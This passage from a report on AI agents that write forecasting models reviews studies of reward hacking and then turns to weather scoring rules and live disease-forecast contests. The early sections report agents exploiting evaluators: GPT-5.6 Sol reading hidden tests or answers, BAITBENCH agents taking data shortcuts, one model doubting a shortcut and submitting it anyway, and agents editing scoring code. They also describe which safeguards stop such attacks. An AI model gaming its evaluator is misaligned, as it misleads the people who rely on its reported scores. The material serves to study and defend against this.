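When evaluators notice that a model has exploited the scoring, they still have to decide what to do with the affected results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to make this choice in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model benefits from a bug in the test environment or from a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate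 of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In some tasks, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

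The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

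Estimates from the same model's attempts at the same tasks therefore differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on a rule that people had to choose. If METR had published only its scoring program's number, without checking for cheating, it would have reported the largest estimate. The reliability of a single automatic score is uncertain until someone has checked how the model earned it.

The damage from an exploit is harder to undo in an agent loop. METR could remove individual attempts and recalculate, but when a loop has kept a script that exploits the evaluator, every later script may build on it. The researcher then has to repair the evaluator and restart the search from the last sound version.

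### Rates in data science, and the gap in forecasting

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, ran the closest published test to Shin's setup. They gave seven agents a script to edit, an evaluator they were not allowed to change, a log, and instructions based on autoresearch, the code that Shin also adapted. The agents had to predict a number or a label from artificial tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that improved the score on a public test set but not on hidden data:

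- In one task, the rows came from groups with different average outcomes that the other columns could not explain. The public test had the same groups as the training data, so a script could look up each group's average, but the hidden data had new groups.
- In another, rows in the public test had near-copies in the training data, with the same outcome.
- In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could be right more than half the time.

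Language model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a score. The rate was 82.5% in the group task, 72.5% with the near-copies and 16.3% with the coin flips.

These figures need careful interpretation because the judges' definition did not require intent and also covered ordinary optimisation that had settled on a misleading score. Looking up a group's average isn't always a mistake. A model that will forecast admissions for the same 50 states next winter should learn each state's usual level. Half of the runs had instructions that explicitly warned against overlapping groups and duplicates, and these runs are more informative than the half with no warning about such shortcuts. The rate was still 54.0% with the warning, compared with 60.2% without it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%. Asking agents to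 judge the validity of each attempt as they logged it made no difference.

In most of the flagged runs, the agents' records showed that they had noticed the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in about a third of its flagged runs, but submitted the solution anyway.

Prasad and colleagues had first run five agents on the original autoresearch task, which is to improve the training of a small language model. They saw no cheating, even when they set unattainable targets. They credit the clear instructions and compulsory logging. But BAITBENCH's instructions closely follow the original ones, including the advice to combine previous near-misses, and most of its runs still ended in an exploit. A likelier explanation is that the original task offered no easy shortcut. If so, the risk of cheating in a forecasting project depends heavily on its data and evaluator.

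*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied agents that could edit the evaluator. The agents worked on credit risk, image recognition and classifying film reviews, and were told only to improve the score. They tried to change the scoring code in half of the episodes. The study counted any edit to how the score is computed or reported as an attempt, whatever its purpose, though many of the edits did inflate the score. It used two small, older language models and two agent designs in equal numbers. The rate was 50% with both language models, which would also occur if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The rate is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

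*LeakBench* (2026) is closer to forecasting, since its agents write models that predict clinical outcomes from data available at hospital admission. It measures leakage, meaning the use of data that would not be available at that point. Explicitly telling agents to use only admission data did not reliably prevent leakage. Only a program that checked each model and reported violations to the agent reduced leakage to zero in ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 31%.

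Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for agents that build forecasting models. Xu and colleagues, who developed the energy forecasting agent SEA-TS, write that agents driven by a score "frequently" produce code with flaws such as leakage, but they give no figure. The closest figure in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of training AI agents by trial and error, is from a cricket-betting task in which the agent won 61.8% of its bets, against 57.5% for a well-calibrated betting market. The paper describes this advantage as consistent with the model remembering results from its training. The agent did not build a forecasting model, and its advantage did not come from a fault in the scoring program.

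Outsiders would have trouble measuring from published work how often agents exploit their evaluators. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in machine learning. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without a record of the discarded attempts and their scores, nobody can count how many exploited the evaluator. The rates from tables of artificial data or from hospital records are no substitute, because opportunities for exploitation differ too much between tasks.

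### Safeguards and what they miss

The four-file design forbids the agent to change the evaluator, and a developer can enforce this by keeping the evaluator where the agent has no permission to write. A stricter version recomputes every score elsewhere, using a clean copy of the evaluator and the saved model. Atinafu and Cohen tested this and a second protection, which blocks access to the test data during training. They used scripted attacks that tried to alter the score and to read the test data, with 120 episodes per arrangement for each language model. The results were the same for both models:

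| Protection | Altered score succeeded | Test data reached the training code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score recomputed from a clean copy | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

A project needs both protections, since each stopped one attack and had no effect on the other. With ordinary agents, recomputing the scores made a typical episode 25 to 31% longer, a modest increase. A difference between the reported and recomputed scores doesn't prove tampering, because the two also differed in 11 of 240 control episodes in which the agent had changed nothing.

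Recomputing a score with the same program repeats the program's mistakes. In the invented hospital example, a clean copy of the evaluator would skip the same 20 missing forecasts and report the same RMSE of 10. A second evaluator, written by someone else from the definition of the score, would be more likely to expose the fault. In BAITBENCH, the agents exploited the data they were given to model, so protecting the scoring code would have made little difference.

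Hidden test data exposed the exploits in BAITBENCH. In the two tasks scored by RMSE, flagged solutions typically had an error 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public test, compared with 0.012 for the other solutions. The difference was this large because Prasad and colleagues had removed the shortcuts from the hidden data. A forecaster's holdout is usually scored by the same evaluator as the search, so omitting holiday forecasts would improve the holdout score as well.

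The evaluator also has to keep the answers hidden from the agent. *Avalon-M1* reports finding 60 training environments that gave the agent part of the reference answer, mostly through feedback texts, error messages or extra information attached to a tool's output. Those environments now return only whether an answer was correct, along with scores and counts. An evaluator for forecasts could leak answers in the same way if its error messages included the observed values.

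Automated code review can catch flaws that don't show up in the score. In Vesper, a second agent reads every scored program and excludes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. This is stricter than the penalty in SEA-TS, which still allows a flawed program to have successors. It is less clear how well such reviewers work. The two main judges in BAITBENCH agreed on 93.6% of the runs, but they had seen the hidden scores, which a reviewer inside a search should not see. On the coin-flip task, where an overfitted solution can have clean code, one judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%.

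The benchmark audits allow a better comparison between AI and human reviewers, although those reviewers were checking the evaluator rather than the submissions. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent-based review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. In FrontierMath, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the final figure after human review was 42%. AI reviewers thus found most of the faults after people had overlooked them for months or years. It would make sense to have both an agent and a person review a forecasting evaluator before the search begins.

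A developer can also test the evaluator on forecasts whose scores are known in advance. The error should be zero when the forecasts are the observed values themselves and nonzero when those values are shifted by one week. The evaluator should reject or penalize a file with missing forecasts, and it should reproduce a hand-calculated score for the baseline. These tests take minutes and would catch the fault in the hospital example.

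A more demanding test runs the whole agent loop on artificial data for which the best possible forecast is known. For example, if each week's count is last week's plus a random change, with larger changes around holidays, no method can beat last week's count on average. The agent's winning script will probably still beat it on the search sample, by luck. On a new artificial record of many thousands of weeks, almost all of that lucky lead disappears, so a script that is still clearly ahead must be benefiting from a fault in the evaluator. The test can't reveal faults in the real data, such as hospital counts recorded under the wrong date, so somebody still has to compare a sample of the observations with their original source.

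## When a better score does not mean a more useful forecast

Even with a correct evaluator and clean data, an agent can improve the score while making the forecast less useful. Each scoring method favors a particular kind of forecast, which may not be the kind people need. The clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where AI models have beaten physics-based models on average error but still blurred storms and underestimated record heat.

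### How squared error favours blurred forecasts

Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall tomorrow at either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecaster who predicts 10 mm at one town and none at the other is exactly right half the time and off by 10 at both towns the other half, when the squared errors add up to 200. The expected total is therefore 100. A forecast of 5 mm at both towns is always off by 5 at each, so its total is always 50. The second forecast therefore gets a better RMSE, although it describes an outcome that never happens and would lead neither town to prepare for heavy rain.

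The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Switching to absolute error, which favours the median, doesn't solve the problem. If rain were certain to fall on just one of three towns, each equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error would be no rain anywhere.

An agent can produce this kind of blur without training a neural network. If one model puts the rain at A and another at B, averaging them gives 5 at each place and halves the expected squared error. Agents often combine models, as TimeSeriesScientist and several of ERA's programs did. Averaging can also flatten the forecast peak of an epidemic. Suppose hospital admissions will peak at 1,000 in either the third or the fifth week and be 400 in the other. Averaging the forecasts for these two outcomes gives 700 for both weeks, and a hospital that relied on that average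 would have too few beds at the peak.

According to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, AI weather models trained only to minimise average error commonly blur cold fronts and tightly wound storm centres. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes the wider problem, drawing on a workshop with more than 200 experts. It was published by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. Meteorologists traditionally computed scores after a forecast to judge its quality. Many AI systems now use the same scores in training, so the choice of score shapes how the model behaves. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts with too much rain.

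### FastNet's training objective

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, and the Alan Turing Institute changed the training objective of their AI weather model, FastNet, to reduce the blur. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, first trained the model on squared error and then continued with an objective that splits each weather map into waves of different lengths. For each wavelength, the error is

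$$\left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2 + 2\max(P_f,P_o)\,(1-C)$$

where $P_f$ and $P_o$ are the strength (squared amplitude) of the waves in the forecast and in the actual weather. The coherence $C$ is 1 if the two patterns line up perfectly and lower if they don't.

Ordinary squared error has the same form, but with $\sqrt{P_f P_o}$ in place of the maximum. Using the maximum removes the incentive to blur. Suppose the actual waves have an amplitude of 1 and the forecast's coherence with them is only 0.5. A forecast at full amplitude has an error of 1 under both formulas. Halving the amplitude lowers the ordinary squared error to 0.75 but raises the modified error to 1.25.

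Retraining FastNet with the modified objective made its RMSE a few percent worse but kept much more fine detail in its maps. For Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022, the retrained model predicted peak winds more accurately from about five days ahead. Both versions underestimated the fall in pressure at the storm's centre, probably because their grid points are about 110 km apart. In other intense storms, the version trained on squared error tended to predict pressure that was too low and winds that were too weak, which is physically inconsistent because lower pressure normally brings stronger winds. The retrained version was more consistent but tended to overestimate the wind in some extreme cases.

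Dunstan and colleagues also tried penalising errors in how sharply the weather varies from place to place. Each change to the training could slightly worsen the RMSE on its own, but the model trained with all the changes had almost the same squared error as the original and produced much more realistic maps. A loop that keeps a change only if it lowers the RMSE would probably have rejected each one separately and never tried them together.

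### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each patch of land and each calendar month, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring patches.

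Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lower RMSE at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018.

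This failure did not show up in the overall average because heat records are so rare. The study covered 244,450 patches of land at two times a day, and only about 1 case in 1,100 was a heat record. Suppose an AI model has an RMSE of 2.0 degrees in ordinary cases and 4.0 on heat records, while a physics-based model has 2.1 and 3.0. Their overall RMSEs are 2.003 and 2.101, so the AI model appears better. Its RMSE on records could exceed 21 degrees before its overall score became worse than the physics-based model's. An agent that reduced the AI model's RMSE on records from 4 degrees to 3 would improve the overall score by less than 0.002 degrees, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

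The definition of an extreme also matters. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) tested its model on the hottest 2% of cases for each place and time of year, which are far more common than records. The model identified these cases better than HRES at five and ten days ahead, but not at 12 hours.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred rewards exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its name. In the rain example, suppose the evaluator scores only the town where rain fell. A forecast of 5 mm at both towns has a squared error of 25 there. Predicting 10 mm at one town, picked at random, and 0 at the other gives an error of either 0 or 100, which averages 50. Predicting 10 mm at both towns gives a perfect 0, because the false alarm at the dry town doesn't count. An agent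 could exploit this with a single line of code that raises every forecast to the level of a typical extreme.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared the models on measures that count false alarms, where HRES still beat GraphCast. Zhang then joined a second team to examine the scoring itself. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three AI models on record-breaking weather in 2022, comparing all four with the same reference data. The results for heat records, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, were:

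| Model | Records missed | False alarms as a share of forecast records | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally came first. When they used a score that also penalises false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. All the models contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records and differed mainly in how readily they forecast one. An emergency service that fears missing a heatwave might reasonably prefer HRES, while a company that loses money on every false alarm might prefer Aurora.

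Blurring alone doesn't explain why HRES did better on the records. In the rain example, a definite guess made at random scores worse than the blurred forecast, even when only the wet town counts. HRES must therefore lean towards extremes or handle them better in some other way. It forecast one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, which suggests that it exaggerates heat. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation, that AI models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data, remains plausible.

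### Newer models

The AI models in these tests give a single forecast. Newer ones produce an ensemble of dozens of possible forecasts, so they can express a 50% chance of rain at each town without blurring. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. At three days ahead, their Brier scores for whether a heat record would occur were 21% and 24% lower (better) than ECMWF's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to 9–16%, but its corrected Brier score was still worse than the AI models'.

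Newer AI models appear to have overtaken the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat, but the result depends partly on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Measured against data from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better at that lead time, by 7% and 10%.

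The study covers one year and doesn't test cold or wind. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that two researchers from the *Science Advances* study are now testing probabilistic models and suspect that these will also extrapolate poorly.

### What an agent can still optimise wrongly

A threshold-weighted score concentrates on extremes but still penalizes false alarms. Under the version of squared error that counted against HRES, with a threshold of 40 degrees, the penalty is 4 if the forecast is 38 and the temperature reaches 42, but 12 if the forecast is 42 and the temperature reaches only 38. Biegert and colleagues point out that this may not suit users for whom a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm. When the temperature reaches 42, the penalty is the same whether the forecast was 39 degrees or 20. An agent could therefore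 cap every forecast at 40 to avoid false alarms, and it would have no reason to get the temperature right on ordinary days.

Weighted scores for probabilities avoid the cap because they give credit for a well-judged 20% chance of extreme heat. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score compares the forecast distribution with the outcome only above the threshold. It counts every day, including those without extremes, so it penalizes false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to models that give single forecasts, after converting each forecast into a distribution that fits the test data as well as possible. By this measure, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models for extremes in most settings in 2020, one of the years in which HRES had done best on records.

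The conversion makes the comparison fairer to models with different aims, but it uses only the order of the forecasts. Lowering all of a program's temperature forecasts by ten degrees would not change its score, so an agent should not use this score as its only target. Even an ordinary probability score ignores how rain in one place relates to rain in another if it treats each place separately. A model that gives each of two towns a 50% chance of rain gets the same score whether it expects rain in exactly one town or in both or neither, a difference that matters to a rescue team serving both.

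Using several scores makes these faults easier to notice. After the workshop, according to WMO, researchers planned to compare AI and physics-based models on basic scores, extreme events, physical consistency and regional performance, among other things. An agent loop still needs a rule for keeping or discarding a change. If the rule averages the scores, the agent can offset a loss on one with a larger gain on another. A rule that rejects any change that worsens a score would have rejected FastNet's modified objective.

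Additional scores can have weaknesses too. Dunstan and colleagues measured whether FastNet's maps had the right amount of detail at each scale, and for some variables this measure improved as the forecasts went further ahead. This happened because an artefact of the model's internal grid added false fine detail, which offset the blur. An agent scored only on this measure could improve its score by adding random noise to a blurred map.

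A simple precaution is to keep one score hidden from the agent. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it is circular to train and judge a model with the same score, and whether it is unfair to the model to judge it with a different one. Fairness matters less during a search, where the hidden score is there to catch problems. If the RMSE keeps falling while a hidden measure of storm strength gets worse, the researcher has reason to check the forecast maps.

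Physical checks test whether parts of a forecast, such as wind and pressure, are consistent with each other. Physics-based models have many of these relationships built in, but AI models have to learn them. Bröcker and colleagues warn that an AI model may behave correctly in the cases examined and still fail in others. A forecast can also pass every check and be wrong. For example, an agent could copy a real weather map from the same date in an earlier year, which would be physically consistent and perfectly sharp. In one test, penalising errors in local changes removed unrealistic honeycomb patterns from FastNet's forecast of Storm Ciarán, a violent storm that hit Europe in November 2023. But five days ahead, the smoother-looking forecast placed the storm's centre too far west.

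A decision-based score measures what happens when people act on the forecast. Suppose towns A and B each have an underpass that floods in 10 mm of rain. Closing it in advance costs €1,000, and a flood in an open underpass costs €10,000. Crews close an underpass if the forecast is 8 mm or more.

| Forecast for A and B | Expected squared error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50 | €10,000 |
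| 10 and 0 | 100 | €6,000 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | €2,000 |

The forecast with the lowest squared error leads to the highest cost because both underpasses stay open. Closing both is the best decision, so an agent scored on cost would learn to predict 10 mm at both towns. But if a reservoir collects rain from both towns, that forecast would lead its manager to prepare for 20 mm when only 10 mm can fall.

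The agent could instead forecast probabilities and let the evaluator work out the cheapest action. Closing an underpass is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 10%, so the crews would close both at the true probability of 50%. But a program that always forecast 11% would lead to the same closures and get the same score as one that forecast the true probability. If the cost of a closure rose to €2,000, crews using the 11% forecast would leave both underpasses open. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to score the forecasts over a range of costs, including those of users such as the reservoir manager.

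## Testing on outcomes that have not happened yet

Anyone who tests a forecasting model on past data has to keep the outcomes out of the model, the agent and the data files, and can rarely be sure that they have. A prospective test avoids this problem because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but confirming a small advantage can take years.

### What a live test removes

Suppose a developer starts submitting weekly forecasts of hospital admissions in November, using a program that an agent wrote. On Christmas Eve, the program and its rivals can use only what hospitals have reported by then, so the developer doesn't have to reconstruct vintage data (the data as they stood on the forecast date). The January peak hasn't happened yet, so it can't be in the training data of the language model that wrote the program or of any pretrained model the program calls. The developer also can't have picked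 this program over 200 others because it did well this winter. A retrospective holdout rules out that kind of selection only if nobody has already used it to choose a model.

Feeding old data to a model in the right order is not the same as testing it on outcomes that have not happened yet. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) took an agent through 81 weeks of US COVID-19 data, from June 2021 to December 2022. Each week the agent gave every state one of five labels, from a substantial fall in hospitalizations to a substantial rise. It saw the correct labels only after finishing all 50 states, then used them to write short lessons for later weeks. It got 62.9% of the labels right, compared with 56.1% for the same language model without the lessons.

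This procedure stops the agent from using next week's count, but the test is still retrospective. The language model may have read about the Omicron wave in training, and the researchers could have adjusted their design after seeing its results for those weeks. Their comparison with the CDC's ensemble also looks doubtful. The ensemble got 32.5% of the labels right overall, but only 13.9% and 16.5% in the last two of the five periods, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is probably because its forecasts don't translate well into the five labels. In a live contest, both sides would have submitted the same kind of forecast in a format the organisers had published beforehand.

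### What it leaves in place

The results of a live test still depend on how its organisers compute the score. Ranking by RMSE favours blurred forecasts, and a team that skips the hardest weeks can look better than it is.

Teams can also enter several models for good reasons, such as comparing two methods under the same conditions. The influenza charts that CDC (2026) published for 14 February list two entries from Georgia Tech and three with Los Alamos in their names. If a team later reports only its best entry, it benefits from luck. Suppose chance moves each model's average for the season by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). The best of three equally good, independent models will then look about 4 points better than it is, on average. Google had only one influenza entry in those charts, so this problem does not affect its result for that disease.

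### ERA's live season

ERA, the Google system whose lead in 2024–25 came largely from corrected data, was tested live the following winter. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) used it to write models for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). According to Google Research (2026), the team began submitting influenza forecasts when the CDC's challenge opened in November 2025. Each week it submitted new forecasts for every US state, up to four weeks ahead. Late in the year it also joined the CDC's COVID-19 hub and a new hub for RSV. Google's influenza entry still appears in the CDC charts for 30 May 2026, so it had been through at most 31 weekly rounds by then.

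Martinson and colleagues report that their forecasts "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC hubs' ensembles. This could mean anything from a tie to a clear win, but even a tie would be a good result. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that the CDC's influenza ensemble ranked among the top performers, while the performance of individual models varied from season to season.

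Bracher and Funk go further and write that the new system topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. Google's own April account is more modest. A later report by the Turkish technology site Webtekno, *Google Yapay Zekâsı Gribe Yönelik Hastane Yatışlarını Tahmin Etmede Zirvede*, adds the CDC's end-of-season result for influenza.

| Disease | First live forecasts | Reported standing | Who computed it |
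|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | November 2025 | At or near the top in April | Nicholas Reich's public leaderboard |
| Influenza | November 2025 | First of 39 models at the end of the season | CDC, according to Webtekno |
| COVID-19 | Late 2025 | At or near the top in April | Nicholas Reich's public leaderboard |
| RSV | Late 2025 | Similarly strong | Google |

The claim of first place is therefore well supported only for influenza. In April there was no public RSV leaderboard, and Google relied on its own analysis. Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the other two leaderboards but is also a consultant to the project and a co-author of the paper. This conflict of interest is limited because outsiders can recompute the rankings from the hubs' time-stamped forecasts.

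Bracher and Funk are right that the method changed. ERA had earlier picked a single program based on just six weeks of scores, whereas Martinson and colleagues combined several machine-written models into an ensemble. Combining models gives up the chance of picking the best one, but it avoids depending entirely on one that scored well by chance.

The RSV forecasts were a harder test in one respect, because there was little past data, which is why Martinson and colleagues call RSV a "cold start". An agent loop can overfit more easily when the record is short, so a good live result is more reassuring for RSV than for a disease with a long record.

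What the result shows about agents depends on how much people did between submissions. If someone checks each week's file and removes an implausible forecast, the leaderboard score reflects that person's judgement as well as the programs. Martinson and colleagues say that the system discovered its models autonomously, while Webtekno describes the result as a combination of AI and human expertise. Both can be true, because a search can run unattended while people decide what to submit. The season is therefore strong evidence about Google's forecasting operation as a whole, but weaker evidence about what its agents could do alone.

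Martinson and colleagues also changed parts of the system in retrospective experiments. Scoring candidates on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, and an automatic judge kept the programs faithful to the scientific theories they were meant to implement. The scale may have helped by limiting how much a program could gain from fitting a few states with many patients. The live season did not test either feature separately. Google's published rankings also use the WIS of log-transformed counts, so a search that optimises a log-scale score is optimising something close to the ranking measure.

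### Why this does not settle the 2024–25 dispute

The claim that ERA beat the COVID-19 ensemble by 11% was about programs that ERA had chosen and run on corrected data. The live forecasts came from different programs, combined in a different way, in another season. The new rankings also use a different scale from the ordinary WIS used to calculate the 11%. Google's success in 2025–26 therefore does not show whether its earlier programs would have succeeded in real time. Bracher and Funk see no contradiction between the live success and their criticism, because the method had changed substantially and relative performance "can fluctuate markedly over time".

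Comparing ERA's average scores in the two seasons would not show whether it had improved either. Absolute errors depend on how many patients arrive and how quickly the numbers change, so a quiet winter makes every model look accurate. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026), which tested forecasts of the combined hospital burden of influenza, COVID-19 and RSV both retrospectively and live, therefore recommends comparing models within the same period and at the same horizon.

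Unlike the retrospective test, the live season showed that ERA-built models can compete with the best human teams when working from incomplete, current data.

### How long it takes to confirm a 5% gain

In an invented example, a new model competes with a hub's ensemble. Each week, an evaluator computes the percentage difference between their average WIS across all states. These differences have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the new model's true advantage is 5%. How many weeks would it take to confirm that advantage?

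The developer uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a model with no advantage would pass only 5% of the time. The developer also wants 80% power, which means that a model with the full 5% advantage should pass 80% of the time. For independent weeks, the number required is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.487\times 25}{5}\right)^2 \approx 155$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the true advantage. The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the standard normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

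Consecutive weeks are not independent, however. A model that reacts too slowly to a rising wave will probably do badly for several weeks in a row. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of $r$, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further week, the required number grows by about

$$\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

At a correlation of 0.5 this factor is 3, so the developer needs about 465 weeks. With 30 forecast weeks in each winter, that is more than 15 seasons. Larger gains take much less time:

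| True gain | Independent weeks | Weeks at a correlation of 0.5 | Seasons of 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 966 | 2,898 | 97 |
| 5% | 155 | 465 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 39 | 117 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 30 | 1 |

(The last column uses the correlated weeks, and the formula is only approximate for very short records.)

A season of 30 correlated weeks contains about as much information as 10 independent weeks, so the season's average difference has a standard error of about 8 points. A model that is really 5% better would pass the test only about 16% of the time and would finish behind the ensemble in roughly one season out of four. A model with no advantage would finish at least 5% ahead in roughly one season out of four.

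A standard deviation of 25 points is an assumption, but swings of that size do occur. ERA's retrospective forecasts were 33% better than the ensemble on one date in December 2024 and 12% worse over three dates in April 2025.

First place among many entrants calls for even more caution. If 39 equally good models compete for such a season and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best will appear about 12% better than the average entrant by chance. Google's influenza result may still reflect skill, because Google also did well for COVID-19, and an entrant no better than the others would rarely do well in several contests. But the ranking alone can't show how much of the lead would remain next year.

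### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

States are not independent either, so 30 weeks of data from 50 states do not amount to 1,500 separate tests. A holiday delays hospital reports across the country, and a model that is wrong about a new virus variant will be wrong in nearly every state.

Suppose the weekly difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 35 points in any single state. If the 50 states were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of only 5 points, and about six independent weeks would be enough to confirm a 5% gain. If the correlation between any two states is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is

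$$35\sqrt{\frac{1+49\times 0.5}{50}} \approx 25$$

The 155-week requirement above uses this figure. The 50 states together provide about as much information as two independent states. Adding 50 more places with the same correlation would reduce the requirement to 153 weeks, and adding an unlimited number would reduce it to 152. The luck that all the places share in a given week doesn't average out across them, so only more weeks can reduce its effect.

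Other series have the same weakness. Forecasts one and two weeks ahead partly concern the same outcomes. The COVID-19 hub began accepting forecasts of emergency department visits in June 2025, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*, but visits and admissions tend to rise in the same wave. Three diseases give more information than one, though they share hospitals, holidays and reporting systems. New series can still show whether a model works for another disease or region, even if they add little evidence about its average advantage.

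Testing a model on more weeks from the same winter can't show how well it forecasts a different kind of winter. AP's *US flu activity fell for a second week* (2026) reports that an H3N2 virus dominated the 2025–26 season and that about 90% of the H3N2 infections analysed came from a strain that differed from the one in the vaccine. The following season started unusually early. By late November 2026, H1N1 made up 98.8% of the influenza A viruses that laboratories had subtyped, according to IBTimes Australia's *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump*. Cumulative hospitalizations per head were the highest for that point in the season since 2010–11. The CDC's forecasts for the week ending 12 December ranged from 10,900 to 41,400 admissions. A model that has learned to predict a peak around New Year could forecast one of these seasons very well and the other poorly.

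Past rankings also changed. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the CDC's influenza ensemble came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Some models stay near the top for longer. In KJZZ's *This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective* (2026), Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University says his team's model ranked first among individual approaches in two of its three seasons and near the top in the other. Three good live seasons are better evidence than one, although this is the developer's own account.

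Fox's model is also an alternative to Google's approach. Martinson and colleagues argue that expert teams can't build a custom model by hand for every disease and place, and that automatic search removes this bottleneck. Fox's team instead built one general model, which assumes that a virus returns at about the same time each year, that neighbouring states have similar epidemics, and that a small or large season in one state will be small or large in others. The team developed it for US influenza and now uses it for COVID-19 and RSV, and in other countries. An agent-built system therefore has to be worth its cost compared with a general model as well as with hand-tuned ones.

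### Live competitions for weather and other series

Few forecasting competitions are live. *Learning to forecast* (2022) describes a series of energy forecasting competitions in which organisers released historical data in weekly instalments. Entrants faced realistic deadlines, but the outcomes had already happened. The M6 financial forecasting competition ran live, with twelve monthly rounds from February 2022 to January 2023. If monthly differences between two models varied as much as the weekly ones in the invented example, twelve independent rounds could be enough to reliably detect an advantage of about 18%, but not 5%.

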